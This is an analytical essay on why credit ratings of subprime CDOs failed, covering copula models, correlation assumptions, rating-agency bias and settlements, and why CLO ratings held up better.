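By July 2009, 56.1% of the BBB subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. S&P's CDO model had assumed that 0.488% of such bonds would default within three years. By MacKenzie's account, it also assumed that their asset correlation was 0.3. The default rate, the correlation figure and the Gaussian copula that combined them could each have made the CDO ratings too high.

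### Changing one input at a time

The large-pool formula gives the chance that more than 56.1% of a very large pool of BBB bonds would default. The table shows the result for S&P's inputs and for a more pessimistic value of each. The 5% is the probability one bank assigned in 2005 to its housing "meltdown" scenario, in which many BBB bonds would probably have failed. The 0.8 comes from the informal exercise in which specialists at one agency modeled the mortgages directly.

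| Default probability | Asset correlation 0.3 | Asset correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.488% | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 660 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 36 |

For S&P's own inputs, Φ⁻¹(0.488%) is −2.584 and Φ⁻¹(56.1%) is 0.154, so:

> (−2.584 − 0.837 × 0.154) / 0.548 = −4.95, and Φ(−4.95) = 0.00004%

A three-year outcome with a chance of 1 in 36 should occur about once a century. It should occur about once in 2,000 years if only the correlation is corrected, and about once in 5,000 years if only the default probability is corrected, so neither correction is enough alone.

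With a default probability of 0.488%, no correlation could have made the chance of more than 56.1% of the bonds defaulting as high as 1 in 36. Even at a correlation of 1, all the bonds would default together only once in 205 periods. With any copula, the chance could not exceed 1 in 115, because the average default rate would then be above 0.488% even if no bonds defaulted in the other periods. A higher default probability could explain the outcome without a higher correlation, but it would have to be about 18% to bring the chance up to 1 in 36.

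How much of the blame belongs to correlation depends on whether it is corrected before or after the default probability. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 makes the outcome about 4,100 times as likely when the default probability is still 0.488%, but only 46 times as likely when it is already 5%.

### What one crisis can reveal

The crisis supplied only one number, the share of BBB bonds that defaulted (*x* = 56.1%). Rearranging the large-pool model gives the value of the common factor *M* that would produce it:

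> *M* = (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − *ρ*) · Φ⁻¹(*x*)) / √*ρ*

This is one equation with three unknowns (*p*, *ρ* and *M*), so very different explanations fit the same result.

| Default probability | Asset correlation | *M* needed | Chance of an *M* this low | Defaults in a median period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.488% | 0.3 | −4.95 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.8 | −1.92 | 1 in 36 | 0.01% |
| 18% | 0.3 | −1.92 | 1 in 36 | 14% |

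The first row explains the defaults as extraordinary bad luck, and the crisis is strong evidence against it. The other two rows make the outcome equally likely, so the crisis is not evidence for one over the other.

If the default probability had been 18%, about 14% of BBB bonds would have defaulted in a median three-year period. Hardly any mortgage bonds defaulted before 2007, which favors the high correlation over an 18% default probability. That inference assumes that the bonds of 2006 resembled earlier ones, and there is evidence that they did not. Li, who led a team modeling subprime mortgages before the crisis, told Puccetti and Scherer that new loans were defaulting at three to five times the rate of early ones, and sometimes at six or seven times. He said that if this continued, the bonds in the ABX index were worth 30 or 40 cents on the dollar, though they still traded near face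 value at the time.

### Tail dependence

The criticism of the Gaussian copula concerns how it treats extreme events. Suppose two bonds, A and B, each default if their hidden score falls in the lowest fraction *q* of its possible values. Their tail dependence is the chance that B defaults given that A does, in the limit as *q* approaches zero:

> tail dependence = lim (*q* → 0) Probability(B's score is in its lowest *q*, given that A's is in its lowest *q*)

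For a Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1, the limit is zero. If A's score is −*h*, B's score has an average of −*ρh* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *ρ*²). To default too, B must fall a further (1 − *ρ*)*h* below that average. As *h* grows, so does this gap, while B's standard deviation stays the same, so the chance shrinks to nothing. (A's score may be below −*h*, but for extreme values it is rarely much below.)

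A common alternative is the t copula, which multiplies all the normal scores by one shared random number. When that number is large, every score is likely to be extreme. An extreme score for A therefore suggests that B's score is also more spread out than usual, and the chance that B defaults stops falling. For a t copula with four degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean fatter tails) and a correlation of 0.3, the tail dependence is:

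> 2 × *t*₅(−√(5 × 0.7 / 1.3)) = 16%

Here *t*₅ is the cumulative t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The Gaussian copula with the same correlation behaves as follows:

| Default probability of each bond | Chance that B defaults if A does, Gaussian copula |
|---|---|
| 3.74% | 12% |
| 1% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

The difference between the copulas is therefore largest for bonds that the model treats as very safe.

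Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) show in *The Devil Is in the Tails* that ordinary correlation does not capture this difference. They drew 5,000 pairs of values from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, which has tail dependence, both with a correlation of about 0.7. Both values were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 Gaussian pairs and 70 Gumbel pairs, and more than three above in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs. Donnelly and Embrechts believe many companies would have avoided AAA tranches of CDOs if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula.

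Repeating the BBB calculation with the t copula gives some support to that view:

| Default probability | Asset correlation | Gaussian copula | t copula, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.488% | 0.3 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 3,100 |
| 0.488% | 0.8 | 1 in 660 | 1 in 360 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 180 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 30 |

With S&P's inputs, the outcome is almost 900 times as likely under the t copula as under the Gaussian copula, though still very improbable. When the default probability and the correlation are both higher, the choice of copula makes little difference.

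Li was more skeptical. He recalled that quantitative analysts at Lehman Brothers promoted the t copula for a couple of years, but that users found it gave nearly the same values for CDO tranches as the Gaussian copula. This may be because traders fitted both copulas to the same market prices, which would have removed much of the difference.

Donnelly and Embrechts raise another objection, which applies to every copula. A copula describes how defaults occur together without modeling the economic causes, so it offers no direct way to estimate what a 20% fall in house prices would do to a CDO.

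### Would other assumptions have supported the AAA ratings?

*The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages* (Hull and White, 2010) tested how large the AAA tranches could have been under the agencies' criteria. It required a AAA tranche to have less than a 0.1% chance of loss over five years, in line with Moody's records for AAA bonds. Its fat-tailed alternative to the Gaussian copula was the "double t" copula, in which the common factor and each mortgage's individual factor follow t distributions with four degrees of freedom.

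*Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages* (Hull, 2010) includes a table that gives results for many combinations of assumptions. The base case uses a Gaussian copula, an expected default rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.1 between mortgages and a fixed recovery rate of 75%.

| Change | Lowest attachment point for a AAA mortgage bond |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Default rate of 20% | 13.9% |
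| Correlation of 0.3 | 17.2% |
| Recovery falls as defaults rise | 17.3% |
| Double t copula | 18.7% |
| Double t copula, and recovery falls as defaults rise | 37.2% |

The AAA bonds in the GSAMP deal attached at 20.65%, so they would have passed after any one of the first four changes. Hull and White conclude that the AAA ratings of mortgage bonds were "not totally unreasonable". But assuming a fixed recovery of 75% is generous, because a pool can then never lose more than 25%, even if every borrower defaults. The last row shows how much more protection the bonds would need without that assumption.

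For ABS CDOs, Hull and White used a two-level model like the one described earlier, where *α* is the national share of each pool's common risk. They built a CDO from 100 BBB tranches, each covering losses between 4% and 5% of its own mortgage pool. The table shows the lowest attachment point for a AAA tranche of that CDO when the correlation between mortgages in the same pool is 0.1.

| Copula and mortgage default rate | *α* = 0.05 | *α* = 0.25 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.75 | *α* = 0.95 |
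|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 5% | 5.3% | 16.1% | 36.2% | 66.3% | 98.3% |
| Gaussian, 10% | 29.7% | 62.3% | 89.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Triple t, 5%, recovery falls as defaults rise | 84.1% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the BBB bonds deserve their rating, because the large-pool formula gives each of them a 1.3% chance of loss, below the 1.8% five-year default rate that Hull and White took for BBB. The CDO's rating then depends on *α*. The average junior AAA tranche of a mezzanine CDO attached at 25%, which is enough for a AAA rating if *α* is 0.25 but not if it is 0.5. If the mortgage pools were already spread across the country, *α* should have been close to 1.

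In the second row, each BBB bond has a 14% chance of loss, and a 25% attachment point is too low even when the pools are almost uncorrelated. Either error alone was therefore enough to make the CDO's AAA rating wrong, but both are needed to explain how many BBB bonds defaulted.

The first two rows use the Gaussian copula. An agency could have kept the copula and still rejected most AAA tranches of mezzanine CDOs by applying it to the mortgages instead of to the BBB grades. Hull and White conclude that those AAA ratings "cannot be justified".

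### When the correlation is uncertain

Suppose an analyst thinks that the asset correlation is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The average is 0.3, and in the earlier example of a pool of BBB bonds, a tranche attached at 40.7% just meets Fitch's AAA figure at that correlation. But the analyst's actual estimate of the tranche's risk is the average over all three possibilities:

> (0.00% + 0.19% + 1.12%) / 3 = 0.44%

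That is more than twice the AAA limit. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the risk far more than a correlation of 0.1 would lower it. To bring the average back to 0.19%, the attachment point would have to rise to about 52%, which would reduce the AAA share of the pool from 59% to 48%. Uncertainty about the default probability would reduce that share further.

Uncertainty of this size was realistic even for company debt. Heitfield (2008), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations*, studied a CDO of 100 bonds, each with a 5% default probability and an asset correlation of 0.20 with the others. For the tranche covering losses from 12% to 15%, an analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.15 would underestimate the risk by more than half, while one who assumed 0.25 would overestimate it by 75%. Heitfield cites earlier simulations, including some by Tarashev and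 Zhu, of how such errors affect estimates of portfolio losses.

Data on more loans would not have removed the uncertainty. In *The Past as Prologue*, Heitfield (2009) considers a hypothetical analyst who observes an unlimited number of loans each year and already knows the correlation and the loss after default. The only unknown is the loans' default probability, whose true value is 10%. The table shows the middle 90% of the analyst's estimates for two investments with almost the same true default probability.

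| Years of data | Senior tranche (true value 0.91%) | Single loan (true value 0.92%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03–3.50% | 0.31–1.92% |
| 10 | 0.12–2.66% | 0.44–1.59% |
| 30 | 0.34–1.81% | 0.62–1.28% |

An estimate for the tranche needs about 30 years of data to be as precise as an estimate for the loan based on five years. Subprime lending had about a decade of history, and the agencies also had to estimate the correlation.

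A wrong correlation assumption also affected every CDO that an agency rated with it, so the error acted like another common factor. According to Heitfield, Moody's later began publishing scores showing how sensitive its structured-finance ratings were to its assumptions.

### The charge against Li's formula

In February 2009 the journalist Felix Salmon wrote about Li's model in *Wired*, under the title "Recipe for disaster: the formula that killed Wall Street". Donnelly and Embrechts object to the impression that one actuary's formula brought down the banks, but they note that Salmon acknowledged its defects were already known. The mathematician Masaaki Sibuya had proved in 1960 that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. Embrechts warned risk managers about this in a talk in New York in March 1999, a year before Li's paper appeared.

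Traders saw the model fail in May 2005, when S&P cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Prices of CDO tranches moved so sharply that on some days the standard model could not match them at any correlation. The *Wall Street Journal* described the model's limits on its front page that September, before the record year for ABS CDOs.

Interviews from before the crisis also show that many users distrusted the formula. MacKenzie and Spears (2013) report in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* that five quantitative analysts gave their opinion of it before the crisis, and four were critical. The fifth came closest to defending it, but admitted that it lacked fat tails. Two of the critics had made important contributions to such models.

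Banks kept using the Gaussian copula partly because of how they paid traders. A trader wanted the expected profit from a ten-year deal to count toward that year's bonus, and accountants would allow this only if a credible model supported the valuation. The safest choice was the model that every other bank used. J.P. Morgan developed the base-correlation version but adopted it for its own valuations only a year later, because everyone else had.

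MacKenzie and Spears call Salmon "quite wrong" to focus on Li. The trading desks that used Li's method lost money on company debt, sometimes a billion dollars or more, but MacKenzie and Spears estimate that it took losses of about $20–50 billion to destroy a global bank. Losses that large came from ABS CDOs, which the agencies mostly rated without Li's method. MacKenzie and Spears put more weight on two-step rating and on default rates estimated in good years.

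Li went further and told Puccetti and Scherer that, from a modeling perspective, the Gaussian copula had "nothing to do with the subprime crisis". His own team used a different kind of model for subprime mortgages because borrowers can repay early as well as default, and a pool may contain thousands of loans. He also pointed out that Moody's had long rated CDOs with its binomial method.

Li's defense works for the mortgage bonds but not for the CDOs built from them, because S&P rated those CDOs with a Gaussian copula, even if it did not use Li's version. Moody's is better evidence for his defense, because its binomial method was more generous than the copula.

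The agencies' models also did harm because sponsors knew how they worked. S&P let anyone download CDO Evaluator, so a sponsor could check a planned deal before submitting it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimization programs to find the pools with the highest interest that would still support large AAA tranches. High interest usually means that investors see more risk, so such a search tends to select the bonds whose risk the model most underestimates. Even a model that was right on average would have rated pools chosen this way too highly.

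## How much did fees and discretion matter?

The banks that designed pools to suit a rating model also paid for the rating, so a low correlation figure helped an agency's business whether or not its analysts believed it. The agencies later admitted that their correlation assumptions had been too low. According to Griffin and Tang (2011) in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, the agencies said they had extrapolated the assumptions from historical data and that fees had not biased them.

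### Pressure to keep market share

Moody's gave its rating groups targets for market share, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. In 2003 the executive Brian Clarkson praised one group for rating 96% of its market against a target of 95%. He blamed another group's fall from 84% to 75% mainly on competitors that had eased their standards. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, someone at the company asked in an internal email whether a drop in its share of CDO deals from over 98% to 94% was a "reason for concern".

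Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, testified that Clarkson told him he was known for making too many comments on deal documents and asked him why he should not be fired. At S&P, a 2004 email proposed a meeting about adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals".

This evidence shows that managers wanted market share and that some analysts feared for their jobs, but not how far the pressure changed the ratings. In October 2008 S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers.

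### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang measured how often analysts departed from their own model. They studied one agency's records for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, and identified the agency as S&P in a later paper.

For each pool, Griffin and Tang compared the largest share that could be rated AAA under the model with the share that was actually rated AAA. They called the difference the adjustment. The table uses figures from their 2009 draft. CBOs are CDOs backed by corporate bonds.

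| Type of CDO | Number | AAA share implied by the model | Actual AAA share | Average adjustment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS CDOs | 373 | 71.7% | 79.8% | 8.1 |
| CBOs | 96 | 62.4% | 72.8% | 10.4 |
| CDO-squareds | 54 | 56.8% | 71.5% | 14.7 |
| CLOs | 393 | 56.6% | 72.6% | 16.0 |
| All | 916 | 63.4% | 75.5% | 12.1 |

Analysts raised the AAA share above the model's result for 84% of the CDOs, and they raised it most where the model allowed the least AAA debt. For the 20% of CDOs with the lowest model results, they raised the average AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. For the 20% with the highest results, the average adjustment was about zero. The average adjustment across all CDOs reached 18.2 percentage points in 2007.

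An adjustment of this size can greatly increase the risk of a single tranche. Suppose a very large pool has an asset correlation of 0.3 and no recovery after default, and its top 63.4% just meets Fitch's AAA limit of a 0.19% chance of losing money. If the AAA tranche is enlarged to 75.5% of the pool, the large-pool formula gives it a 0.9% chance of losing money, nearly five times the limit.

Griffin and Tang found that the CDO manager's experience, outside insurance and access to emergency cash explained almost none of the variation in analysts' adjustments. The model left these features out and the agencies said they considered them, so they could have been good reasons to depart from it. Another good reason could have been a separate analysis of the CDO's cash flows showing that a tranche could survive larger losses than its attachment point suggested. But among the 408 CDOs with the necessary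 data, those that did better in that analysis tended to get smaller adjustments.

If the adjustments had reflected real strengths, CDOs with larger ones should have held up at least as well as the others. Instead, their AAA tranches suffered worse downgrades by July 2009. An adjustment ten points larger went with odds of a worse downgrade that were 21% higher after all the controls, or 38% higher after controlling only for the type of CDO. (The draft reports odds ratios of 6.8 and 25.6, but these are for a change of 100 points.)

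Griffin and Tang also found that the model often used the wrong standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA tranches met only the agency's published default limit for AA. New deals then began to meet the AAA limit, though the agency kept using the looser one to monitor older deals. On its own, using the looser limit added only about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share. They estimate that, after both departures, the average AAA tranche had only as much protection as a BBB rating required.

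Even so, the adjustments explain little of the AAA investors' losses on ABS CDOs, which received the smallest adjustments. Cordell and colleagues estimated that ABS CDOs issued in 2006 would lose 72% of their principal. In a CDO with the average proportions in the table, a 72% loss would cost the AAA investors 65% of their money. If analysts had followed the model exactly, the AAA investors would still have lost 61%.

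### Two teams, one model

After one team rated a CDO, a surveillance team monitored it using the same model. The surveillance team did not have to win business from banks. In a 2011 paper, Griffin and Tang compared the two teams' inputs for 355 CDOs that had a surveillance report within 180 days of the rating.

The reports expressed correlation as the standard deviation of the pool's defaults divided by what it would be if the bonds defaulted independently. The rating team's average was 1.78, and the surveillance team's was 0.116 higher. The surveillance team also put the average quality of the pool a third of a notch lower. According to its model results, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer passed the AAA test, but the agency had not yet downgraded those tranches.

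The reported measure is √(1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*) for *n* equal bonds with a default correlation of *r*. In a pool of 100 bonds, an increase in this measure from 1.78 to 1.896 means the default correlation rises by about a fifth, from 0.022 to 0.026. Raising the asset correlation of BBB bonds from 0.3 to 0.8 would multiply their default correlation by about five. The surveillance team was more cautious, but its figures were far from sufficient to predict what happened.

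The gap between the teams appeared mainly from 2005 to 2007 and was most common in ABS CDOs. Managers often finished buying a CDO's assets after it was rated, which could have changed the pool's risk, but the gap remained for pools that were already complete or nearly complete. CDOs with a larger gap in correlation later had worse downgrades. These results fit the view that contact with customers made the rating team more lenient, though the study had no direct evidence of why individual analysts chose their inputs.

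### Did issuers shop, or did agencies cater?

Fees can inflate ratings even when every analyst is honest. Suppose two agencies estimate how much of a pool deserves a AAA rating, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the bank always hires the agency with the higher estimate, the AAA tranche will be 2.8 points too large on average. Economists call this rating shopping, as distinct from rating catering, in which an agency relaxes its own standards to avoid losing the deal.

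Benmelech and Dlugosz's *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) found some evidence of rating shopping. It examined 30,499 structured securities, using data on the holdings of 534 ABS CDOs. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, especially if that agency was S&P. But more than 80% of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies and were less exposed to shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz think one of the main causes of the collapse was overreliance on models that ignored how an economy-wide shock makes debts default together.

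Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, reached a different result for CDOs. In a sample of 2,790 CDOs, tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one of them. If issuers shopped for ratings and agencies kept to their standards, the tranches with both ratings should have been safer. Investors seem to have believed they were, because they accepted lower interest on them.

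The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because they covered different securities and Benmelech and Dlugosz's data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. But ratings shopping alone cannot explain why so many tranches failed after two agencies had approved them.

Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' inputs for 716 of the CDOs. The agencies' default probabilities for the same pool differed by 30.3% on average, and their default correlations differed by 57.2%. In a common model, these inputs gave AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5%, yet the agencies usually rated exactly the same tranches AAA.

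Moody's and S&P reached agreement partly by adjusting their results toward the more lenient competitor. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P adjusted its result upward by 7%. In the opposite case, Moody's adjusted its result upward by 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss their results with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had offered. Witt, the former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that underwriters readily threatened to drop an agency to gain leverage.

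Larger adjustments predicted worse downgrades at both agencies, and the agency that had originally judged a pool riskier later downgraded it more. These findings count against the alternative explanation that an agency moved toward its competitor because both had noticed a strength that its own model missed. The evidence is therefore stronger for catering than for pure shopping, although agencies have a reason to cater only if issuers can shop.

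### Choosing the worst bonds with a given rating

A sponsor could also exploit the ratings by filling a CDO with the bonds that paid the most interest for their rating, which didn't require persuading an analyst to change anything.

Suppose half of all BBB bonds have a 1.5% chance of default over ten years and the other half have a 5.98% chance. The average is 3.74%, so Fitch's figure is correct for BBB bonds as a whole. If investors can partly tell the two groups apart, the riskier bonds pay more interest, and a sponsor who seeks high interest will buy mostly those. In the extreme case, every bond in the pool has a 5.98% chance of default. With an asset correlation of 0.3, a tranche that attaches at 40.7% then has a 0.65% chance of loss, more than three times the AAA limit it just met in the earlier example.

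Selecting bonds for their high interest can also raise the correlation among them. Investors demand extra interest for bonds that are likely to fail in a general downturn, so the selected bonds tend to be exposed to the same common factor.

Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012), in *Lemons and CDOs*, tested whether CDO sponsors had chosen worse bonds. They matched the contents of 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 with a database of more than 84,000 asset-backed securities. Bonds placed in CDOs suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as other bonds with the same initial rating. The downgrades were still 50–100% more severe after accounting for the bonds' interest rates and other visible features. CDO buyers would therefore have struggled to detect the problem from public data.

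The bonds that performed worst were those that appeared both in CDOs that owned their assets and in synthetic CDOs, which took on risk through credit default swaps. These bonds had an average of 2.5 ratings, compared with 2.1 for bonds outside CDOs, so extra ratings did not keep weaker bonds out of CDOs.

ABS CDOs also displaced the investors most likely to object to weak bonds. MacKenzie calls the earlier buyers of mezzanine tranches "gatekeepers" because they studied the risk of a mortgage pool before buying. CDO managers who chose bonds by their rating and interest rate had less reason to study the pool.

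The study does not establish that sponsors knew how bad the bonds were. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite an argument by Cordell and colleagues that most dealers probably did not know the full risk, because dealers kept many of the most senior CDO tranches.

### What S&P and Moody's acknowledged

S&P and Moody's both settled with the US Justice Department and a group of states. S&P's agreement resolved a federal lawsuit that accused it of defrauding investors, along with the states' lawsuits. Moody's agreement resolved three state lawsuits and other potential claims.

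| | S&P | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2015 | January 2017 |
| Total payment | $1.375 billion | $863.8 million |
| Federal penalty | $687.5 million | $437.5 million |
| Paid to states and the District of Columbia | $687.5 million | $426.3 million |
| Number of states | 19 | 21 |

In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* for the 2015 settlement, S&P acknowledged that business concerns had affected updates to CDO Evaluator. In 2004 the head of its CDO group wanted a new version to improve results for investment-grade deals by two to three notches to gain market share. He resisted changes proposed by a senior analyst because he thought S&P would lose business because of them. In July 2005, after an investment bank complained about the new version, S&P "toned down and slowed down" its release.

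S&P also acknowledged that on February 7, 2007, before the mass downgrades, its surveillance staff recommended a public warning on the junior tranches of about 30 mortgage deals. A committee that included staff who rated new deals approved warnings for tranches from only 11. According to several colleagues, the head of mortgage surveillance regularly complained that executives blocked downgrades to protect the business, though she wrote at the time that she was "fine with where we are". S&P continued to rate CDOs backed by subprime bonds until July 10 without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected. These events are stronger evidence against the defense that S&P made honest mistakes than a low correlation figure chosen years earlier, because S&P's own staff had already warned it.

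Moody's acknowledged a different departure from its public standards in its own Department of Justice *Statement of Facts*. Starting in April 2004, it allowed some Aaa CDO tranches to have an expected loss equal to the geometric mean of its limits for Aaa and Aa1, the next grade down. If the Aa1 limit is ten times the Aaa limit, the geometric mean is about 3.2 times the Aaa limit. Moody's extended this practice to more CDOs in 2005 and did not announce it to the general market, though many banks knew about it.

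According to the minutes of the 2004 decision, the change was made because the Aaa limit was far stricter than the historical record of Aaa companies and because it had become "a serious business issue" for synthetic CDOs. The first reason had some merit, since even a limit 3.2 times looser would still have been stricter than that record. But the change misled investors who relied on the published standard.

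The statement also shows that, contrary to the usual account, Moody's analysts stopped calculating the expected loss of mortgage bond tranches rated below Aaa in 2001. They instead used a tool designed to reproduce the ratings of an older model that had calculated it. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that an initial check showed the resulting ratings were "4 notches off". The bonds rated this way included those used in mezzanine CDOs.

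Neither agency admitted breaking the law. PBS reported that the government did not force S&P to admit wrongdoing, and Moody's (2017) said its agreement contained no finding of a violation. Moody's also agreed to keep its commercial staff out of rating decisions and to have its chief executive certify compliance for at least five years, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's*.

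### Could bias explain errors this large?

MacKenzie argues that the agencies' standards slipped only modestly, while subprime bonds defaulted at rates from 12 to more than 300 times what S&P had assumed. On this view, a slightly stricter agency would have made much the same mistake.

In S&P's CDO model, lowering a bond from BBB to BBB− multiplied its assumed three-year default rate by 1.8. If each further notch had the same effect, a bond rated four notches too high would be about ten times as likely to default as its rating implied. BBB subprime bonds defaulted at 115 times the assumed rate, so even a four-notch error would leave a factor of about 11 unexplained.

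But the factor of 115 overstates how wrong the forecast was, because it compares the forecast with one very bad outcome. An analyst who had assumed a 5% default rate would also have been wrong by a factor of 11, and 5% was the probability one bank gave to a housing meltdown in 2005. Four notches would therefore cover most of the gap between S&P's figure and a reasonable warning. However, the facts Moody's acknowledged do not show that fees caused its four-notch error, because the tool dated from 2001 and was meant to reproduce earlier ratings.

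Fees may have mattered more by giving the agencies little reason to look for mistakes. S&P refused to pay for a mortgage model based on its largest set of loans, and neither agency rebuilt its CDO ratings from the mortgages up. Either agency would have lost business if its results had been stricter. But several banks that paid for the ratings also kept tens of billions of dollars of the senior tranches and lost heavily on them, which suggests that many of those involved believed the ratings.

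## Did ratings of pooled company loans hold up better?

The agencies that misjudged ABS CDOs also rated collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which pool loans to companies. Issuers paid for the ratings of both, S&P ran both through CDO Evaluator, and both had large AAA tranches cut from risky debt. In Griffin and Tang's sample, analysts raised the AAA share of CLOs an average of 16 percentage points above the model's result, twice as much as for ABS CDOs. Yet S&P's records show no default on a AAA tranche of a CLO during the financial crisis or since.

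### The default record

By May 2025 S&P Global had rated more than 23,000 tranches of US CLOs over about 30 years, and 67 of them had defaulted.

| Original grade | Issued before 2010 | Defaulted | Issued from 2010 | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1,540 | 0 | 5,210 | 0 |
| AA | 616 | 1 (0.2%) | 3,996 | 0 |
| A | 790 | 5 (0.6%) | 3,349 | 0 |
| BBB | 783 | 9 (1.1%) | 3,394 | 0 |
| BB | 565 | 22 (3.9%) | 2,497 | 15 (0.6%) |
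| B | 28 | 3 (11%) | 486 | 12 (2.5%) |

Only 1.1% of the older BBB CLO tranches defaulted, compared with 56.1% of the BBB subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007. S&P no longer rates any of the older CLO tranches, so their record is complete. The record of the newer ones could still get worse, because junior tranches can fail late. For example, a BB note from a December 2006 CLO defaulted in November 2017 (S&P Global Ratings, 2018).

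S&P last downgraded a AAA tranche of a US CLO in 2012. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, it lowered 10.6% of its CLO ratings, according to S&P Global Ratings (2021). That was the largest number of CLO downgrades since the financial crisis, but S&P downgraded no AAA tranches, and only one tranche of any grade defaulted.

More recent problems have also been limited to the lower tranches. *CLOs Uncovered*, by PGIM, an asset manager that invests in these securities, reports more than 100 S&P downgrades of junior US tranches in 2025, including 32 that started at BBB. It also reports Europe's first post-crisis default, in a tranche rated B.

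### What was different about the loans?

S&P Global's *BSL CLO Primer* (2025) describes a typical deal whose pool holds loans to more than 300 companies in about two dozen industries. Most of the companies are rated around B, well below BBB. The AAA tranche makes up 64% of the deal, so its investors lose money only after the pool has lost 36%.

S&P's analysts enter a separate rating for each company, so their model covers the debts that pay the investors, unlike the two-step ratings of ABS CDOs. The model also counts the benefit of diversification only once. A company has many risks of its own, such as a failed product or the loss of a large customer, so pooling loans to 300 companies removes far more risk than pooling 100 BBB mortgage bonds did.

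A CLO also has only one layer of tranches, so its losses build up gradually, unlike those on the thin BBB bonds behind an ABS CDO. If 10% of the loans default and repay 40 cents on the dollar, the pool loses 6%, and the bottom 8% of the deal absorbs all of it. At that recovery rate, 60% of the loans would have to default before the AAA tranche lost money, even without excess spread. In April 2025, S&P expected an average recovery of 57.5%, which would raise the figure to 85%.

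Analysts also had far more evidence about companies than about mortgage bonds. Researchers have used records of US corporate defaults since 1979, which cover several recessions, and new defaults occur every year. In 2024, 130 companies that had a rating at the start of the year defaulted, and 97 of them were in the lowest categories, CCC and below (S&P Global Ratings, 2025). An agency can use such figures to check its company ratings each year, but it had no comparable check on mortgage bonds before 2007.

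### How strongly do company defaults cluster?

The low number of CLO defaults does not prove that the agencies had estimated correlation well. In *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, Nickerson and Griffin (2017) found that the agencies assumed a default correlation for CLOs of 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 after it. Nickerson and Griffin estimated it at 0.12.

Their estimate is higher because it combines two sources of joint default. One is the risk that models already include, such as measurable features of companies that worsen at the same time. The other is frailty, a risk that many companies share but nobody observes directly.

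Earlier research had found signs of frailty, meaning hidden factors that affect many companies' default risk at once. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) found that observable factors could not explain all the clustering in US corporate defaults from 1979 to 2004. The rest could come from frailty, from contagion (one company's failure causing another's) or from errors in the model of each company's risk. *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) found strong evidence of frailty. On its test portfolios, conventional methods underestimated extreme losses by about a factor of ten.

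A small example shows how the two sources combine. Suppose that companies have a 5% chance of default in good economic conditions and 15% in bad ones, and that each is equally likely. The average is 10%. If nothing else links the companies, the default correlation between any two of them is:

> (average of *p*² − 10%²) / (10% × 90%) = (1.25% − 1%) / 9% = 0.028

If a hidden factor is also equally likely to halve every company's risk or raise it by half, the default probability can be 2.5%, 7.5% or 22.5%, with 7.5% twice as likely as either of the others. The average is still 10%, but the average of *p*² rises to 1.56% and the correlation to 0.063. An analyst who knew only about the economy would get the average default rate right but miss more than half of the correlation.

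Nickerson and Griffin's figures are default correlations, while the larger 0.3 in S&P's model was an asset correlation that, for companies, applied only to pairs in the same industry. For two loans that each have a 20% chance of default, an asset correlation of 0.3 implies a default correlation of 0.16. In a pool spread evenly over 24 industries, only about 4% of pairs share an industry, and S&P assumed no correlation between the rest, so the average default correlation is about 0.007. This is close to the agencies' 0.01, so the two figures could reflect nearly the same assumption.

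The next table converts the three default correlations into asset correlations. It then applies the large-pool formula to a CLO in which each loan has a 20% chance of defaulting over the CLO's life and the AAA tranche attaches at 36%.

| Default correlation | Asset correlation, BBB bonds (3.74% default probability) | Asset correlation, loans (20% default probability) | AAA tranche loses money, 57.5% recovery | AAA tranche loses money, 40% recovery |
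|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.06 | Almost never | 0.0005% |
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.01% | 1.3% |

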